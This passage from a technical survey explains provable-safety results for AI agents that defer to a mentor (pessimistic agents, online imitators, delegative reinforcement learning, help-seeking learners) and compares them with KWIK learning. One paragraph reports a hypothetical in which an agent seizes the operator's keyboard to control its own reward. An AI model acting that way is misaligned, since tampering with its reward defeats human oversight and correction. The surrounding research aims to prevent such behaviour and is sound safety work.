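The proof relies on a rival world-model, μ_E, which is identical to the truth until E happens and pays nothing afterwards. The agent's class has to contain this model, which is why the theorem limits the computation needed to check for E. The argument then has four steps:

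1. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so no observation can favour one over the other. The ratio of their weights stays at its initial value, which is c_E.
2. The true model's weight seldom falls far. The probability that it ever drops to 1/c of its prior value is at most 1/c.
3. The models outside the top set have a combined weight below 1−β. If μ_E has more weight than that, it must be in the top set.
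4. While μ_E is in the top set, any policy that would cause E at this step has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent either finds a policy with a positive value or, if there is none, queries the mentor.

Since c_E is the ratio of the two prior weights, c_E w(μ) is the prior weight of μ_E. Suppose w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001. Then μ_E starts with a weight of 0.00001, and to keep the probability of failure below 1%, the designers must set 1−β to one ten-millionth. The true model's weight would then have to fall to a hundredth of its initial value before μ_E could leave the top set.

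Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even be able to recognise it when it happens. If we can trust the mentor never to cause some catastrophe, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause it either. The guarantee also covers many events at once without the probabilities of failure adding up, because only step 2 can fail and it does not depend on the event. If the true model keeps enough weight, the agent respects every precedent whose c_E is above a certain level.

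But a fixed β protects only against events above that level, which may be hard to reach. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit of program, an event that takes 100 extra bits to detect has a c_E of about 10⁻³⁰, and 1−β would have to be smaller still. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for the first N steps, which would normally raise the true model's weight considerably before the agent starts. This does not help with c_E, which stays the same until E happens.

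The theorem does not distinguish between good and bad events, so the agent is just as reluctant to cause a beneficial event for the first time. Some new events are unavoidable, such as reaching the thousandth step. If the top set contains a model in which all reward stops at that step, every action has a pessimistic value of 0 and the agent queries. The mentor then acts, and the reward that follows refutes the model. A very pessimistic agent must therefore ask its mentor about many harmless possibilities.

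The exception for the mentor's steps matters too. In the coin-tossing example, let E be the event that an observer becomes 99% certain that the choices favour heads slightly. If the mentor made every choice, E would probably never happen. Cohen and Hutter show that with the agent in charge, E happens with probability 1, however high β is. This does not contradict the theorem, provided the agent's class covers the observer's test. With a high β, the mentor's own choice probably takes the observer past 99%, after the agent has brought the history close to that threshold. So even if a mentor rarely causes some event when acting alone, it must also be safe in situations that the agent has created.

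By a corollary of the theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would have no chance of taking, as long as a program can check for such actions within the limit. The corollary does not cover actions that the mentor takes rarely.

Cohen and Hutter also informally discuss an agent that might seize control of its own reward. Suppose an operator types in the reward. Taking over the keyboard looks ideal under a world-model that equates reward with the number typed, but worthless under one that equates reward with the operator's satisfaction. A Bayesian agent has reason to take over the keyboard to find out which model is right, while a pessimistic agent with both models in its top set has reason not to. Cohen and Hutter offer this as motivation and do not claim to have settled the matter.

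### An imitator that uses only agreed probabilities

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, remove rewards from the problem. Their agent tries to choose each action with the same probability as the mentor, whom they call the demonstrator. It needs only a countable class of mentor-models that contains the mentor's true policy, and no world-models.

Earlier theory on imitation assumed an environment that restarts, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash. An imitator in such an environment can finish its training before anyone relies on it. Cohen and colleagues' imitator has to learn while it acts, in an environment that never restarts. Their example is a sales representative who emails clients and cannot restart a damaged relationship.

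The imitator ranks the mentor-models by posterior weight. Its top set includes each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a parameter. With weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 and α = 0.1, the top set contains two models, because the third has only about 8% of the combined weight of the first three. At α = 0.05, the set also includes the third model. Lowering α makes the imitator more cautious, as raising β does for the pessimistic agent.

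The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any top model gives it. Unless the top models agree exactly, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries with the probability left over. Suppose the top set contains two models and there are two possible actions:

| | Left | Right | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.3 | – |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

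If model A is correct, the mentor goes left on 70% of queries. Counting queries, the imitator's run goes left with probability 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.64 and right with probability 0.36, which is 1.2 times the 0.3 it would be with the mentor in charge. This is the largest possible increase, because while the true model is in the top set, a query probability of θ can raise the probability of any action by a factor of at most 1 + θ.

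The imitator learns only from queries. If the two models start with equal weight and α is 0.01, model B drops out of the top set after roughly 56 queries, which take about 280 steps at this query probability. From then on, the imitator copies model A and never queries again.

The rule distinguishes uncertainty about the mentor from randomness in the mentor's actions. If every top model gives each of two actions a probability of 0.5, the imitator picks one at random without querying, even though the mentor's choice is unpredictable. If the models are all deterministic, the imitator queries exactly when its top models disagree, as in enumeration.

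### Keeping rare events rare

Let w be the prior weight of the mentor's true policy and |A| the number of possible actions. Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues limits the expected sum of the cubes of all the imitator's query probabilities to

|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

The imitator queries with a probability that measures how much its top models disagree. Models lose weight if they keep predicting the mentor badly, so if the imitator saw the mentor's choice at every step, the sum of the squared disagreements would be bounded. But it sees the choice only when it queries, so each squared disagreement is multiplied by the query probability. The bound therefore applies to the sum of the cubed query probabilities.

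The bound is very loose in the two-model example. With α = 0.01 and w = 0.5, it is 120 million, whereas 280 steps with a query probability of 0.2 contribute about 2.2 in total. Cohen and colleagues say they do not know whether the dependence on α can be improved. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, which makes the bound grow roughly as 1/w⁴. Following this recommendation requires designers to estimate the prior weight of a policy they don't know, and the paper offers no general method for this.

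By Theorem 2, the true policy stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, which is 98% in the example. The argument is the same as step 2 of the pessimistic agent's proof: the true policy's weight seldom falls far below its starting value. A failure can be permanent, because if an unlucky run of queries eliminated model A, the imitator would copy model B from then on. With no disagreement left in the top set, it would never make the query that could correct the error.

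As long as the true policy is in the top set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the mentor would, except through queries. Its own action probabilities converge to the mentor's. In the coin-tossing example, it would end up choosing heads half the time and miss the extra reward that the pessimistic agent collects.

In return, the imitator gets a guarantee about rare events, which the pessimistic agent lacks. Under Theorem 5, if a bad event would be extremely unlikely within a fixed number of steps with the mentor acting throughout, it is also unlikely with the imitator acting, as long as the true policy stays in the top set. The rarer the event is under the mentor, the lower the limit on its probability under the imitator. Cohen and colleagues assume that the environment and the mentor respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. They do not need an upper limit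 on how bad an event can be, which earlier theory on imitation required. They argue that such a limit makes little sense, because people keep devastating events far less likely than ordinary mishaps.

The proof multiplies the factors of 1 + θ over the run. As θ shrinks, the factors approach 1, so late steps add little. But the bad event might happen mainly in runs where the imitator queries for unusually long, and Theorem 1 limits querying only on average. So the final bound falls only as a power of the logarithm of the event's probability under the mentor.

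In practice this bound is extremely weak. For 100 steps of the two-model example, it drops below 1 only if the mentor's probability of causing the event is less than about 10⁻⁴⁶⁰⁰. Multiplying the factors directly gives a better bound for such a short run. No factor can exceed 2, so 100 steps raise an event's probability by a factor of at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Theorem 5 matters mainly because it shows that an imitator can keep rare events rare over long runs at all, in a setting with no earlier result.

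### Restaurant recommendations for three clients

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on an invented travel agency. Three clients sometimes ask for a restaurant, and the mentor answers with four yes-or-no specifications: whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local dishes and a photogenic interior. For each client, each specification is "yes" with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With 12 probabilities and three possible values for each, the imitator has 3¹², or 531,441, mentor-models.

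A client leaves if the recommendations so far fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the right set. A client who always wants a Michelin star leaves after one restaurant without a star. The imitator cannot recommend such a restaurant by itself while the true model is in its top set, because the true model gives that recommendation a probability of zero.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴ and 20 random seeds, the imitator queried the mentor 486.75 ± 52.63 times in 32,768 steps, or on about 1.5% of steps, and no client left in any run. On five of every eight steps, however, no client makes a request, and all the models predict that the mentor will do nothing. The imitator queried the mentor on about 4% of actual requests.

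A snapshot at step 1,000 of one run shows how cautious the rule is. For one possible answer to the second client, the top models gave probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, and the most probable model gave 0.22. The imitator used the lowest, 0.11, so it chose that answer by itself half as often as it would have using the most probable model.

The experiment shows that the imitator can make few queries even with half a million models, but the conditions are favourable. The true model is in the class, the mentor's habits never change, and each query about a client provides evidence on four separate probabilities. The task also doesn't test the theory's main advance, which is handling a mentor whose choices depend on a long history.

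### What the two papers build on

Neither Cohen and Hutter nor Cohen and colleagues mention KWIK or cite a KWIK paper. Cohen and Hutter modelled the pessimistic agent on Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, which follows the policy with the highest value in any of a finite set of models. The pessimistic agent instead looks for the policy with the best worst-case value. Cohen and Hutter's survey of related work covers robust planning and several algorithms that ask for help when uncertain, all for environments with finitely many states. Cohen and colleagues took the imitator's use of a top set from the pessimistic agent. They also discuss practical imitation systems, including one that defers to a person when an ensemble of imitators disagrees enough.

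The imitation paper comes closest to KWIK theory when it cites Gold's 1967 work on learning by elimination, which discards a hypothesis after a single contradiction. Cohen and colleagues rule the method out because a mentor who acts at random may do something unlikely without proving any model wrong.

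## Help-seeking agents with finite or structured model classes

Cohen and Hutter prove that their pessimistic agent's query probability tends to zero, but they give no limit on how many queries it makes. Other researchers have found such limits by assuming more about the world. Kosoy's agent chooses among a finite list of possible worlds, each with finitely many states. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, allows infinitely many states but assumes that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Both settings still include irreversible errors.

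### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy's agent starts with N hypotheses of equal weight. Each one pairs a Markov decision process with a policy that the mentor, here called the advisor, might be following in it. The hypotheses share states, actions and rewards, but differ in where actions lead and what the advisor does. At each step the agent either acts or delegates to the advisor. If it delegates, it sees the advisor's action and the next state.

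The advisor must be "ε-sane", meaning that in every state it never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run, and it takes a long-run optimal action with probability above ε. The second condition is mild, since with ε = 0.01 the advisor may spend almost 99% of its time on safe but useless actions. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier, stricter setting required the optimal action to be the advisor's most likely choice.

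The agent divides time into blocks and proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of a block, it draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights and adopts an optimal policy for it. This is posterior sampling, a standard method of exploration.
2. Before each action, it checks whether any surviving hypothesis says that the advisor would never take that action in that state. If so, it delegates. Otherwise it acts.
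3. After each step, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule and permanently discards every hypothesis whose weight is below a threshold η.

As long as the agent hasn't ruled out the true hypothesis, it acts alone only when the real advisor might have taken the same action. A sane advisor never enters a trap, so the agent avoids traps without needing to work out where they are.

Suppose the starting state gives a reward of 0.5 per step and action *a* stays there. Under hypothesis 1, action *b* leads to a trap and the advisor always takes *a*. Under hypothesis 2, *b* leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the advisor takes *a* and *b* equally often. An agent that draws hypothesis 2 would take *b*, but it delegates because the advisor never takes *b* under hypothesis 1. If hypothesis 1 is true, the advisor takes *a* every time, and each *a* is twice as likely under hypothesis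 1 as under hypothesis 2. After five delegations, the weight of hypothesis 2 has fallen from 1/2 to 1/33. This is below η = 0.05, so the agent discards hypothesis 2 and takes *a* unaided from then on. If hypothesis 2 is true, the advisor soon takes *b* and the agent learns that *b* is safe.

The delegation bound follows from how much information the agent gains each time it delegates. When the agent delegates instead of taking its intended action, the advisor takes this action with probability above ε under the hypothesis the agent drew, but never takes it under some other surviving hypothesis. Both hypotheses have weight at least η, so watching the advisor yields, on average, information of order ηε or more. (A similar argument covers the case where the agent has just discarded the hypothesis it drew and can find no action that every surviving hypothesis permits.) The agent's initial uncertainty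 among N equally likely hypotheses is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε).

A large η would keep this number small, but it would also make the agent likelier to discard the truth. The probability of that is at most η(N−1), and afterwards nothing protects the agent from traps. Being trapped costs more when the agent plans further ahead, so Kosoy lowers η in proportion to (1−γ)^(1/4) as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The number of delegations is then of order

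(1−γ)^(−1/4).

The agent's planning horizon is roughly 1/(1−γ) steps. The number of delegations grows with the fourth root of the horizon, so a horizon 16 times longer, such as 160,000 steps instead of 10,000, doubles the number of delegations. The share of the horizon that the agent delegates falls to an eighth.

The probability of exceeding this bound by a large factor is small and shrinks as the horizon grows, but an unlucky agent may delegate far more often than the bound allows. The agent must also fix η and its block length in advance for a particular γ.

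Total regret over the horizon is of order (1−γ)^(−3/4), so a horizon 16 times longer brings eight times the total regret and half the average regret per step. Regret compares the agent with the best possible policy, which may be far better than the advisor's. Kosoy notes that an agent that always delegated could fail by this measure. If no action is dangerous, an advisor who acts at random can count as sane, and an agent that always deferred to such an advisor would keep losing reward at a constant rate.

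Both bounds grow as N^(3/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, so having a hundred times as many hypotheses makes them a thousand times larger. Neither bound applies to an infinite class.

### An advisor who slips

The safety check covers only actions that the advisor never takes under at least one hypothesis. Suppose that in hypothesis 1 the advisor takes *b* by accident once in a thousand times. The advisor now sometimes takes *b* under both hypotheses, so an agent that draws hypothesis 2 takes *b* immediately without delegating. The agent has a 50% chance of drawing hypothesis 2 in the first block, and therefore of ending up in the trap.

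This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an advisor who sometimes enters a trap isn't sane. Oddly, the agent would be safer if its hypotheses left out the slips. It would then delegate about five times before discarding hypothesis 2, and the total chance of the advisor falling into the trap during those delegations would be about 0.5%. A designer could instead forbid any action to which a surviving hypothesis assigns a probability below some cut-off, but the theorem doesn't cover that rule, and the advisor could still slip during a delegation.

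An advisor can also fail by being slow. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* considers a world where a catastrophe may strike at any moment until someone prevents it. Every delay then loses long-run value on average, so a sane advisor would have to begin the best response immediately. Few human advisors could do that, and an AI system would be most useful where they can't. The post therefore divides states into dangerous and safe, and requires full sanity only in the safe ones. In dangerous states, the advisor may lose long-run value at a limited rate. The regret bound depends on how long the best policy would need to end the danger.

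### Surviving every round

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) avoids Bayesian inference because it is often intractable in complex environments. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input described by n numbers, then either acts or queries a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff for a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds.

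Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, and it should approach zero as T grows. This is much stronger than the usual requirement that average regret approach zero. An agent with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per round has only about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds, even though its average risk is low. The agent learns only from queries. It never sees its payoffs, because in reality one can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

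To learn anything about inputs it hasn't asked about, the agent needs some link between them. The paper assumes local generalization. Let m(x) be the mentor's action for input x, and μ(x, y) the payoff of action y there. For some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

If the mentor took an action at x′, then taking that action at a nearby x is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do at x. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure the distance from a new input to the inputs it has asked about.

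Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than T, worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe while the agent is almost certain to cause one. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them all in advance.

The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many equal sections and assigns each one a correct action, independently of the others. A wrong action does no harm at the edges of a section and the most harm in the middle, with the harm rising and falling as steeply as L permits. A query in one section gives no information about the others. With a million rounds, 1,000 queries, 10,000 sections and L = 1, at least 9,000 sections never receive a query, and the agent can only guess there. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of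 0.0025%, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of survival is about one in 77,000.

The number of sections must be between the number of queries and the number of rounds. With a million sections, each wrong guess would do so little harm that the agent would have at least a 60% chance of surviving.

### Few mistakes, each of them cheap

The construction needs a mentor whose policy can switch between actions arbitrarily often. The positive theorem excludes this by requiring the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is learnable in ordinary online learning. One of two conditions must hold:

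- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, in which case an adversary may choose the inputs.
- The class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are "smooth", meaning that the adversary picks a distribution for each input and cannot concentrate it too heavily in any small region.

Rules with a single temperature cut-off can meet only the second condition, because their Littlestone dimension is infinite. The paper shows that a fully adversarial version is solvable for some classes of this kind and leaves the general question open.

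The algorithm has two parts. The first is Hedge, a standard method that keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the class and reduces the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It proposes an action by drawing a policy according to the weights, and it occasionally queries the mentor at random to keep learning. The second part checks whether the input is familiar. It compares the input with those from earlier queries that were prompted by unfamiliar inputs and where the mentor took the proposed action. If none of them lies within a set distance of the new input, the agent asks for help.

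The proof bounds the total added risk by multiplying two limits. Hedge limits how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's, and the familiarity check limits the risk added by each such mistake to L times the set distance. For inputs described by one number, with L = 1 and a million rounds, the agent makes about 100 mistakes that each add at most 0.01% risk, for a total of about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

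The number of queries prompted by unfamiliar inputs is also limited. If the mentor agrees with the proposed action, the new input is at least a certain distance from every earlier input recorded with that action, and a bounded space can hold only a limited number of such points. If the mentor disagrees, the proposal was a mistake, and Hedge already limits the number of mistakes.

The total number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), again ignoring logarithms, and regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)). With one number per input (n = 1), the formula gives about 100,000 queries over a million rounds. With ten (n = 10), it gives about 720,000 queries and a regret of about one half, so the agent asks most of the time and still gets a weak guarantee. This happens because its queries have to cover the space of inputs, and the number of points needed grows exponentially with n.

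A fallible mentor affects this guarantee differently from Kosoy's. Regret is relative to the mentor, so if the mentor's policy has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over the run, the agent's chance approaches 10% or less. But if the mentor is almost certain to cause one eventually, low regret doesn't ensure that the agent will avoid one. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe. Their model also gives the mentor a fixed action for each input, so it can represent consistent misjudgements but not occasional random slips.

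### Two spots on an X-ray

Local generalization fails when a small difference between inputs makes a large difference to what is safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of two X-rays, one with a 3 mm spot and one with a 3.1 mm spot. Normally the two carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped just above 3 mm, an agent that had seen a doctor leave the smaller spot untreated might judge the larger one familiar and leave it untreated too.

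In the run with a million rounds, 100 mistakes were tolerable only because each added a risk of at most 0.01%. A single mistake that added a 50% risk would outweigh all the others combined. The 2024 paper proves that if any departure from the mentor's action is fatal, no algorithm can succeed with a sublinear number of queries, even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

Plaut and colleagues reply that the problem is the encoding. If 3 mm is a medically important boundary, a good encoding of the X-rays would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to construct that encoding itself, but it does need to measure distance under it accurately. They acknowledge that this amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has, so the assumption shifts much of the difficulty to building the detector.

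Kosoy's agent doesn't use distances, but it can make a similar error if its states omit information the advisor responds to. Suppose the advisor can see how dense a spot is, but the agent records only its size. The advisor leaves harmless spots alone and treats dangerous ones of the same size. The agent sees both kinds as one state in which the advisor sometimes does nothing, so doing nothing passes the safety check even for dangerous spots. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, and none of them can describe an advisor who responds to density.

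### Irreversible worlds with infinitely many states

The 2024 paper covers survival but not ordinary reward, and ends with the open question of whether an agent could achieve both in a Markov decision process with irreversible actions and no resets. The 2025 paper shows that one can, under similar assumptions. It measures regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state and comparing their total rewards. If the agent falls into a trap on the first step and the mentor doesn't, the agent's regret keeps growing for the rest of the run.

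Plaut and colleagues reach this result in three steps. They first convert an algorithm that receives the mentor's action in every round into one that receives it only in randomly chosen rounds. They then add the familiarity check, which gives an algorithm that avoids catastrophe. Finally, they prove that if the total added risk of catastrophe for this same algorithm is at most R, its regret in the decision process is at most (T+1)R.

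The third proof splits the agent's loss into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would have reached and the loss from acting worse in the states it is in. Because the agent never sees payoffs, its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The proof applies this guarantee to payoffs that represent the probabilities of moving between states, which limits how far the agent's states drift from the mentor's. That drift adds at most R to the loss per step, or TR over the run. Wrong actions add at most R more.

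The bounds on regret and on the number of queries are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million steps, each bound is about 32,000 when n = 1 and about 530,000 when n = 10. The paper describes the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large. The algorithm also takes a lot of computation, requires the agent to observe the full state, and learns only from its queries. An initial set of recorded examples could reduce the number of queries considerably, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

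Plaut and colleagues point out that Kosoy's agent can approach optimal reward with a poor advisor, while theirs is guaranteed only to approach the mentor's level. They also describe Kosoy's regret bound as linear in the number of states, although Kosoy states it in terms of the number of hypotheses. In their survey of related work, they cite Li, Littman and Walsh's 2008 KWIK paper as an example of research on agents that act cautiously when uncertain, but they do not use it in their proofs.

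### Without a mentor, or without a narrow class

The agent in *Learning When Not to Learn* has no mentor. In each round it either commits to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but may lose any amount, or abstains and receives 0. Rewards change at a limited rate as inputs change, and committing is known to be worthwhile at one familiar input. Unlike a KWIK learner, this agent can't learn by abstaining, because abstaining reveals nothing about what committing would have earned.

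The paper proves that an agent that always commits in the first round, however strange the input, can have infinite expected regret. Caution doesn't help if every input is far from the familiar one, because the agent can't find out whether committing is good or disastrous without trying it. But when inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, an agent that commits only within a trusted region, and stops where the evidence shows harm, achieves sublinear regret. This removes the need for a mentor but requires an action that is always safe, which a moving car, for example, may not have.

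Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, return to general environments and a countable class of world-models. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models allow rewards as low as −L, where L is large. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and risks a large loss. The agent lets a mentor act whenever the best value it can find is −1 or less. It also hands over control at random times, less and less often, to learn what its mentors can do.

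The agent's expected future reward is close to or above its best mentor's on all but slightly more than T^(2/3) of the first T steps. Cohen and Hutter's agent has no such rate. But this standard, like asymptotic optimality, ignores the loss from falling into a trap earlier. A separate theorem gives the safety guarantee that the agent lets a mentor be the first to cause any sufficiently simple event.

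The random handovers to mentors become less frequent only slowly. Around the millionth step, with γ = 0.9, the agent has a 1% chance of starting one, and each lasts about 23 steps, so mentors still make almost a fifth of the choices. The total number of steps mentors take grows without limit as the run continues, so if a mentor had even a tiny fixed chance of a fatal mistake on each step, one would almost certainly happen eventually.

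## Assumptions and model classes compared

KWIK learners and agents with mentors both ask for help when the hypotheses they consider plausible do not determine the answer. But the two lines of work differ in their assumptions about where inputs come from, what a reply contains and what the learner must know in advance.

| | KWIK learner | Imitator | Pessimistic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inputs | Possibly an adversary | Any environment, responding to the history | An environment that one of the agent's world-models describes |
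| What a query reveals | The correct output, or a noisy version | An action drawn from the mentor's policy, which also takes effect | The same, plus the resulting observation and reward |
| What it learns without asking | Nothing | Nothing about the mentor | The results of its own actions |
| What its classes must contain | The target function | The mentor's policy | The mentor's policy and the true world-model |
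| What counts as an error | Any answer that is off by ε or more | Giving actions different probabilities from the mentor's | Earning less than the mentor in the long run, or being the first to cause some event |

### Inputs, replies and errors

The imitator resembles a KWIK learner more closely than the pessimistic agent does. Its input is the history so far, its target function is the mentor's policy, and its label is the mentor's action. Cohen and colleagues bound the imitator's queries without restricting the environment, so the observations could come from an adversary who knows exactly how the imitator works. The pessimistic agent has to learn about the environment that supplies its inputs, so it can cope with an adversary only if some world-model in its class describes that adversary.

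Each history is longer than the one before, so neither agent ever sees the same input twice, and memorization would be useless. The imitator also can't ask its mentor the same question many times and average the replies, as a KWIK learner does with a biased coin. It gets at most one action from the mentor at each history, and it can relate that action to what the mentor would do later only through its models.

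Unlike a KWIK label, a mentor's reply is an action, so it changes what the agent sees next. It also gives the agent an action for the current step, which makes a query useful even when the agent learns nothing from the reply.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent learns about the world from every step, so it can keep correcting its world-models long after its last query, but only where its own actions provide evidence.

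KWIK learners and agents that imitate a mentor are held to different standards of error because their tasks differ. A KWIK run fails if the learner gives a single inaccurate answer. When a mentor acts at random, a single action by the imitator isn't necessarily wrong, because the mentor might have chosen it too. Guarantees for the imitator therefore concern probabilities, either over one step or over a whole sequence of events.

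### An infinite class of simple hypotheses

The size of the class makes the largest practical difference. For example, suppose the true hypothesis, h₀, outputs 0 at every step, and for each n ≥ 1, hypothesis hₙ outputs 1 at step n and 0 at all other steps.

A KWIK learner with this class must abstain at every step, because at step n, hₙ predicts 1 and h₀ predicts 0, and no earlier label could have distinguished them. This is the lock problem with infinitely many codes. Balsubramani calls the demand for certainty "excessively strong" for the finite version, and here it rules out any finite KWIK bound.

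Now let the hypotheses be models of a mentor who chooses action 0 or action 1. The imitator gives each hₙ a prior weight of 2^−(n+1), so h₀ has 1/2, h₁ has 1/4, h₂ has 1/8 and so on. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a parameter of the imitator, here set to 0.001.

Suppose the imitator has queried at every step before step n and has seen 0 each time. These replies have eliminated h₁ to hₙ₋₁. They haven't affected the ratio between h₀ and hₙ, since both predicted 0 throughout. The heaviest surviving model is h₀, followed by hₙ, so hₙ is in the top set if

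2^−(n+1) / (1/2 + 2^−(n+1)) = 1/(2ⁿ + 1) ≥ 0.001.

At step 9 the fraction is 1/513, or about 0.0019, so h₉ is in the top set. Within that set, h₀ gives action 1 probability zero and h₉ gives action 0 probability zero. The lowest probability from any top model is therefore zero for both actions, so the imitator is certain to query. The same happens at each of the first eight steps.

At step 10 the fraction is 1/1,025, just below 0.001. Only h₀ is now in the top set, so the imitator chooses 0 without querying. The weights don't change when it acts without querying, and the models that predict a 1 at later steps have even less weight than h₁₀, so the imitator never queries again. It makes nine queries in total, whereas a KWIK learner would keep abstaining indefinitely.

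If the true policy is h₁₂ instead, the first nine replies are the same and the imitator again stops asking. At step 12 it chooses 0 where the mentor would have chosen 1. This is consistent with the theorem that the true policy stays in the top set with probability at least 1 − α/w. The prior weight w of h₁₂ is 1/8,192, so α/w is about 8.2 and the lower bound is negative.

A smaller α postpones the problem. At α = 0.0002, the imitator queries for 12 steps and discovers h₁₂, but it would miss h₁₃. At α = 10⁻⁶, it queries for 19 steps. Different prior weights don't help either. The weights of infinitely many hypotheses must add up to 1, so only finitely many can be above any given level.

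The pessimistic agent also ignores improbable models, but it keeps testing them. Suppose that every step gives a reward of 1 under world-model g₀, and that under gₙ all reward stops at step n, whatever the agent does. With the same prior weights and β = 0.999, the agent queries at steps 1 to 10 because its top set at each of those steps contains a model in which every policy has value 0. From step 11 on, g₀ alone has more than 99.9% of the weight, so the agent acts by itself, and each further reward still eliminates another model. The imitator, by contrast, never eliminates h₁₀ because it never sees what the mentor would have done at step 10.

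### A prior in place of a finite dimension

In KWIK theory, the number of abstentions depends on the hypothesis class as a whole. If the relevant dimension is infinite, there is no guarantee for any member of the class. The imitator's guarantee depends instead on the prior, so it can differ with which hypothesis is true. In the example, it is strong for h₀ and empty for h₁₂. The imitator can stop querying there only because it ignores hypotheses of low weight, which is correct only if the true hypothesis isn't one of them.

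A learner can use a Bayesian prior and still meet the KWIK standard. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, built a KWIK learner that predicts the next symbol in a sequence from everything before it. They assume that one of K known models, which may be stochastic, generates the sequence. The learner gives the Bayesian mixture's prediction if no plausible model differs much from it, after allowing for the models' prior weights. Otherwise it outputs ⊥. A model stops being plausible once the mixture has predicted the sequence far better than that model has.

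With equal prior weights, the learner abstains at most on the order of

(K/ε) ln(K/δ)

times. Here ε limits the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This matches the best earlier KWIK bound for the problem, and each step takes time proportional to K, where a simple version of the earlier algorithm seems to need K². The learner does have one advantage over an ordinary KWIK learner, since it sees the next symbol whether or not it abstained. According to Lattimore and colleagues, the worst case occurs only when a single model disagrees with the mixture at each step. The hypotheses hₙ have this pattern.

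For a countably infinite class, the prior weight w of the true model replaces 1/K, and the bound grows roughly as (1/w) ln(1/w). The learner uses w to decide when it may answer, but nobody knows w without knowing which model is true. Lattimore and colleagues suggest either assuming a very small value and accepting the extra abstentions, or shrinking the assumed value over time, for instance as 1/√t at step t. They leave the analysis to future work.

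Assuming a minimum weight comes close to assuming a finite class. Because the weights add up to 1, at most 1/w hypotheses can have a weight of w or more. In the illustration, a minimum of 1/8,192 covers 13 hypotheses, h₀ to h₁₂. Enumeration could find the truth among these with at most 12 abstentions, but it would fail, like the imitator, if the truth were h₁₃. The prior adds a ranking, so designers can decide how improbable a hypothesis to allow without drawing up the list themselves.

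Hutter had therefore worked on KWIK before co-writing the papers on the pessimistic agent and the imitator.

### When the truth is outside the class

A KWIK learner must limit how often it abstains even when its hypothesis class doesn't contain the true function, so it can give wrong answers without signaling uncertainty.

In the earlier example of the lamp and the five switches, each of the learner's hypotheses is that a single switch controls the lamp, but the lamp lights only when switches 1 and 2 are both up. The learner first sees those two switches up and the others down. Its hypotheses disagree, so it abstains, sees light and keeps switches 1 and 2 as candidates. Next it sees switch 1 up and switch 2 down. It abstains again, sees darkness and eliminates switch 1. With one hypothesis left, it predicts light whenever switch 2 is up, which is wrong whenever switch 1 is down. It sees labels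 only when it abstains, and it no longer abstains, so nothing corrects the error.

Enumeration can detect a false class only when a label eliminates every remaining hypothesis. With yes-or-no outputs, this never happens under the KWIK protocol, because the learner gets a label only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, and those that predicted the label survive. In Sayedi and colleagues' protocol, which reveals every label, the first wrong answer about the lamp would have eliminated the last hypothesis and shown that the class was false.

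Enumeration has a better chance of detecting that no class contains the truth when outputs are numerical. In the earlier example of the union algorithm, the distance learner predicted 3 for an input of 1 and the line learner predicted 5/3. If the correct output had been 2, both would have been wrong, which would have shown that neither class contained the truth. But if both had wrongly predicted 3, the algorithm would have answered 3 and learned nothing.

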